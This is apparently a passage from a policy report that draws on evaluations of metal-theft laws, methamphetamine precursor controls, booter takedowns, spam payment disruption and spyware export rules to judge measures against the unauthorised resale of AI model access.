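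The 2013 Act made the identity checks compulsory. Kirchmaier and colleagues estimated its effect on theft by comparison with Scotland, which had no similar rules until 2016. Relative to Scotland, thefts fell in the areas that had adopted Tornado late but rose slightly in those that had adopted it early. The paper emphasises the fall, but the two results together are mixed evidence that the Act itself reduced theft. The Act clearly affected dealers, whose turnover dropped by almost 20% compared with pawnshops and other waste businesses, either because they were buying less stolen metal or because the paperwork put off small sellers.

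A case from the United States comes closer to testing a rule by itself. When St Louis, Missouri, limited anonymous cash sales of certain metals, thefts fell by 50% and burglary by 15%. Morgan and colleagues report that the effect remained after they allowed for copper prices and unemployment.

The national total of metal thefts in England and Wales stayed low until at least 2020, but some thieves adapted. Thefts of railway infrastructure fell from 488 in the year to March 2013 to 77 four years later, then climbed to 691 by 2020. Police also told the Home Office that thieves were taking more metal each time. The official estimate of the cost of metal theft in 2011, when thefts peaked, was £220 million. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Metal, Stone and Heritage Crime later put the cost in a single year at nearly £500 million, and counted more than 27,000 catalytic converters stolen from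 vehicles in 2022. The two cost estimates may use different methods, but fewer thefts need not mean a smaller loss.

Lawful dealers carried much of the cost, which the Home Office put at £48 million a year. It estimated that the Act saved telecoms and utility companies £90.5 million a year, but it attributed the whole 70% fall in thefts since 2011 to the Act. If the measures caused a fall of only 30%, those two industries saved about £39 million, less than the Act cost. Savings across all industries would have been about £68 million, so the Act probably still paid for itself, but by a much smaller margin. The burden was heavier for Gypsy, Roma and Traveller dealers who move around, because they need a licence from every council where they trade, and the cash ban means they also need a bank account.

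### Methamphetamine ingredients in the United States

Almost anyone can make methamphetamine in a small laboratory, but most recipes need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which only large industrial plants can produce. The US government has therefore tried to control these ingredients since 1988.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success came in mid-1995, when it disrupted the supply of ingredients to illegal methamphetamine laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly recovered within 18. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success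 to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and warn that it may be hard to repeat with drugs such as cocaine, in a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*.

A 1993 law combined restrictions on ephedrine tablets with more power for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) over suppliers. Illicit drug makers responded to each new federal rule by finding a source it still allowed, and by the early 2000s many were buying ordinary cold medicine.

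Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that can be used to make methamphetamine. Most of them limited how much one person could buy, required identification and made shops keep the medicine behind the counter, and 24 also required a logbook of buyers. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that already had a law with those that did not. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories that police discovered by 36% and production capacity by about 26%, with no sign of recovery in the first year. But the drug's price did not rise, its purity did not fall, and drug tests and arrests showed no reduction in use.

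A rough calculation suggests why. The DEA estimated that US laboratories that made less than ten pounds at a time supplied 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Cutting their output by 26% would remove only about 9% of total supply, even if nobody replaced it. Suppliers in Mexico probably did replace it. The share coming from large laboratories, mostly in Mexico, had fallen from 80% to 65% just before the state laws and then returned to 80%.

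The drug tests could have missed a change that small. The estimate from workplace tests has a margin of error of nearly 10% of the earlier rate. The tests also detect any use in the previous few days, so they would mostly miss reductions in how much regular users were taking. Dobkin and colleagues can therefore rule out a large fall in the number of users but not a slight one.

Some states went further and made the medicines available only on prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that this too could reduce the number of small laboratories, but found no effect on the price of methamphetamine. According to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, the price of a gram of pure methamphetamine fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%. The share of Americans using the drug almost tripled between 2010 and 2018, according to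 *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*.

Reducing the number of home laboratories is still a gain, because they leave toxic waste and can catch fire. But the laws also aimed to reduce drug use, and a count of closed laboratories would have made the laws look far more successful than they were. Counts of banned accounts can overstate success in the same way.

### Attacks for hire and goods sold by spam

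A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called "booters" sell such attacks for about $20 a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police in several countries have repeatedly seized booters' web addresses.

In December 2018, US authorities seized the domains of 15 booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic. One of the booters soon reopened at a new address.

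A larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized 49 web addresses and took about half of the active booters offline. They seized another 13 in May 2023. They also tried to frighten customers. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned people who registered that they were breaking the law, and officers visited some of them.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results using visits to the seized sites and three collections of attack records with more than 47 million entries. After the first wave of seizures, the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. After the second wave, all the seized sites came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

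The reopened sites received 80–90% fewer visits than before. Attacks still recovered, so many customers had probably moved to other booters. Even a 40% cut lasting the full six weeks would prevent less than 5% of a year's attacks.

Police acted against booters everywhere at once, so Vu and colleagues had no unaffected market for comparison. Police also tend to strike just before Christmas, when more people are playing games and attacks normally increase, which makes the effect harder to measure. But all the attack records show that the effect was brief. The operation may have reduced customers' confidence more than it reduced the number of attacks. Users discussed the risk of getting caught, and some operators left the business. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the research, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche tools for committed criminals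 instead of casual ones for teenagers. That would take continual effort. A later operation, which targeted more than 75,000 users, took down another 53 addresses and sent warnings to users, according to ThreatCluster's *Global Crackdown on DDoS-for-Hire Services*.

A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues (2019) found that attacks on British targets stayed level during this period while attacks on other countries kept rising. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and the effect disappeared soon after they stopped. The comparison with other countries makes this evidence stronger than that from the takedown studies, though something else might have held down attacks in Britain at the time.

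Private companies have also acted against the trade. In 2016 the largest hacking forum of the time closed its section for booters, and the sellers scattered to Discord and Telegram. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. The booters' revenue dropped significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency.

Payments offered more leverage over spammers who sold counterfeit drugs and software, because their customers expected to pay by card. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) traced three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, software and imitation luxury goods on offer. A seller could replace a web address almost at once but needed much longer to find another bank willing to process card payments.

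McCoy and colleagues (2012) followed these sellers' banking for two years while brand owners and card networks were getting the sellers' accounts closed. Sustained pressure interrupted sales and drove some sellers out of business, but others found new banks. The closures were a market-level control that relied on the card networks' existing rules, so they needed no new law. The researchers studied closures that were already happening and had no comparable sellers whom the brand owners had left alone, so they could not say exactly how many sales the closures prevented.

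### The spyware comparison

The Atlantic Council article mentioned earlier draws lessons for AI from the spyware market. Spyware companies sell software that secretly takes information from someone's phone or computer, and their customers include governments. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to control exports of weapons and technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely.

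The think tank's own map of the market from 1992 to 2024 found that spyware companies routinely opened subsidiaries abroad to get round restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used one to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. The Atlantic Council compares this with Chinese companies' use of Singapore subsidiaries to buy US AI services. It recommends that:

- every AI reseller and business customer disclose its owners;
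- governments keep track of the officers and owners of restricted companies, who often reappear at new ones;
- the US Treasury screen American investment abroad in AI for cyberattack;
- allied countries adopt similar controls, so that Chinese laboratories cannot simply go elsewhere.

Spyware companies got round rules aimed at particular firms and countries. There is less evidence that the full set of recommendations would work, because no government has applied it to spyware and measured the result.

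The two markets also differ in who uses subsidiaries to evade restrictions. Spyware companies opened foreign subsidiaries to make sales that their governments had restricted. Anthropic wants to refuse Chinese companies, but those companies use subsidiaries to get round the refusal. Ownership disclosure could therefore help Anthropic enforce its existing policy, but it would not by itself stop OpenAI and Google from serving subsidiaries they are willing to accept. Tracking individuals would work best against executives with public careers and would be much less useful against transfer stations, whose operators are often anonymous.

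### Whether combining the measures made the difference

None of these studies directly tests whether enforcement works better when the rules of sale change as well. To test this, researchers would need to observe the same market under four conditions. Let *Y*₀ be the amount of crime with neither measure, *Y*ₑ the amount with extra enforcement, *Y*ᵣ the amount with new rules and *Y*ᵦ the amount with both. The additional reduction that comes from combining them is

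(*Y*ₑ + *Y*ᵣ) − (*Y*₀ + *Y*ᵦ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcement alone cuts crimes from 100 to 90, new rules alone cut them to 80, and both together cut them to 50. Together the measures prevent 50 crimes, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects.

No country observed all four conditions for metal theft. Operation Tornado combined policing with identity checks from the start, and the cash ban then took effect everywhere at once. Britain's fake booters and warnings also accompanied the seizures, so nobody can tell what the seizures would have done alone.

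Measures that included new rules cut metal theft by around a third, while taking down booters worked for only a few weeks. This comparison does not show that the rules made the difference, because copper cable differs from a web service in many other ways. The US medicine laws also combined rules with policing, and they seem to have left drug use almost unchanged. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the metal theft measures worked as a package for at least several months.

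Timing can exaggerate success too. Governments usually act when a problem is at its worst, and a crime at its peak is likely to fall whatever they do. Britain acted on metal theft just after scrap prices had peaked. Kirchmaier and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in scrap prices brings about 1–2% more metal theft, so the fall in prices alone could have produced a large drop in theft.

Published cases may also be more favourable than typical ones. Agencies have more reason to publish an evaluation when the measure worked, and the Home Office was reviewing its own policy. Some researchers on the booter study had helped police choose which sites to seize, although they still reported a disappointing result.

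An AI company could run the missing test by randomly assigning new accounts to faster bans, smaller free credits, both or neither, then measuring how much resold usage each group supplied. Resellers would probably move to the accounts with looser conditions, so the test would overstate how much each measure would achieve if the company applied it to everyone. The company could reduce this problem by assigning conditions by sign-up week instead of by account, so that resellers opening accounts in a given week had no looser option.

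### How AI access compares with these markets

| Market | What AI access shares with it | What is different about AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap metal | Lawful businesses handle the transactions and can check their customers | Requests can move to another country or provider in seconds |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | A few companies make something that is hard to produce | Models do not get used up, and anyone can copy published weights |
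| Attacks for hire | Sellers offer cheap subscriptions and can replace a closed site within a day | Transfer stations depend on accounts that the AI company can close |
| Goods sold by spam | Suppliers need a way to pay or get paid | Most customers of Chinese resellers can pay through WeChat or Alipay |
| Spyware | Companies use subsidiaries to get round national rules | Some developers want to refuse the customers that the rules target |

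The scrap dealer's position is the closest to that of an AI provider that checks its own customers, because both can refuse a transaction and both burden honest people with their checks. But a thief in southern England would have to pay for a long drive to sell heavy metal in Scotland, while a banned Claude user can open another company's website for free. An identity rule that only one AI company applies is therefore likely to displace more misuse to competitors than the scrap rules displaced to Scotland, unless the other companies' models are noticeably worse.

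Transfer stations resemble booters, and seizing their web addresses would probably also interrupt them only briefly. However, seizing a booter's address left its means of attack in place, whereas a transfer station has nothing to sell without access to someone else's model. Police had no direct way to reduce booters' means of attack, but Anthropic can reduce stations' access through its usage limits, free credits and bans, which are the terms in the earlier break-even example.

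The methamphetamine cases raise the question of how much misuse depends on the restricted model. Scammers can already get what they need from open-weight models, an alternative source comparable to Mexican laboratories after 2004. The most advanced hacking is closer to the 1995 case, because only a few companies have the best models. Restricting those models could have a large effect, but only until other developers catch up.

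AI companies could copy Britain's advertising campaign at little cost. Buying from a transfer station usually breaks a contract rather than a criminal law, so threatening prosecution would do little to deter buyers. The companies could instead use the advertisements to warn customers that the operator can read their prompts and that some resellers swap in a weaker model. They could run the advertisements for some search terms and regions but not others, and compare how many people went on to visit the resellers' sites.
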